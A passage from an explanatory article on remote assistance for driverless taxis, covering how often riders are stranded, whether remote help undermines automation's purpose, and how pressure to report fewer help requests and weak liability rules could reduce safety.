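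How often passengers are stranded matters a great deal to regular riders. If one ride in 1,000 strands its passenger, someone who takes 500 rides a year has a 39 per cent chance of being stranded at least once that year. At one in 10,000, the chance is about 5 per cent. Even at the lower rate, a service with 400,000 rides a week would strand 40 passengers in that time. Waymo hasn't published how often its passengers are stranded or how long they wait.

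Remote assistance shortens these waits, because without it every stuck car would need a roadside crew. The problem for access arises when an assistant doesn't answer, and a company can reduce it by adding staff, choosing better places to stop and giving passengers an accessible way to get help.

### Which version of the argument survives?

Needing remote instruction does not always defeat the purpose of automation. Waymo's cars sometimes need help, but each requires only a small fraction of a driver's labour, and they crash less often than human drivers. The purpose is defeated if someone still has to watch every car. If people in other cars were following Tesla's driverless taxis, as the report cited by Futurism suggested, those rides needed at least as many drivers as ordinary taxis, plus a second car.

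The objection that help comes only when the car requests it is also partly right. A company can't use its remote assistants to justify putting less capable software on the road, because they never hear about the mistakes the software makes with high confidence. To deal with those mistakes, the company has to rely on the software itself, on independent monitors or on keeping its cars away from places where they are known to fail.

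Saving labour can also conflict with safety. Koopman warns that measuring how often cars request help can make them less safe if the company is under pressure to reduce the number. This complicates Markey's demand that companies publish the rate, because a company could halve it by programming its cars to request help less readily. The rate would be more useful alongside the share of answers that changed the car's plan, which Markey also asked for, and the number of violations by cars that had not requested help.

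Whether a company keeps enough assistants may depend on who pays for the crashes that happen when it has too few. At $30 an hour, Waymo would save about $9 million a year by cutting the number on duty from 70 to 35. If each serious crash cost the company $10 million, one extra crash a year would wipe out the saving. If the law made it hard for victims to recover damages, the company could keep most of the saving and the victims would bear the cost.
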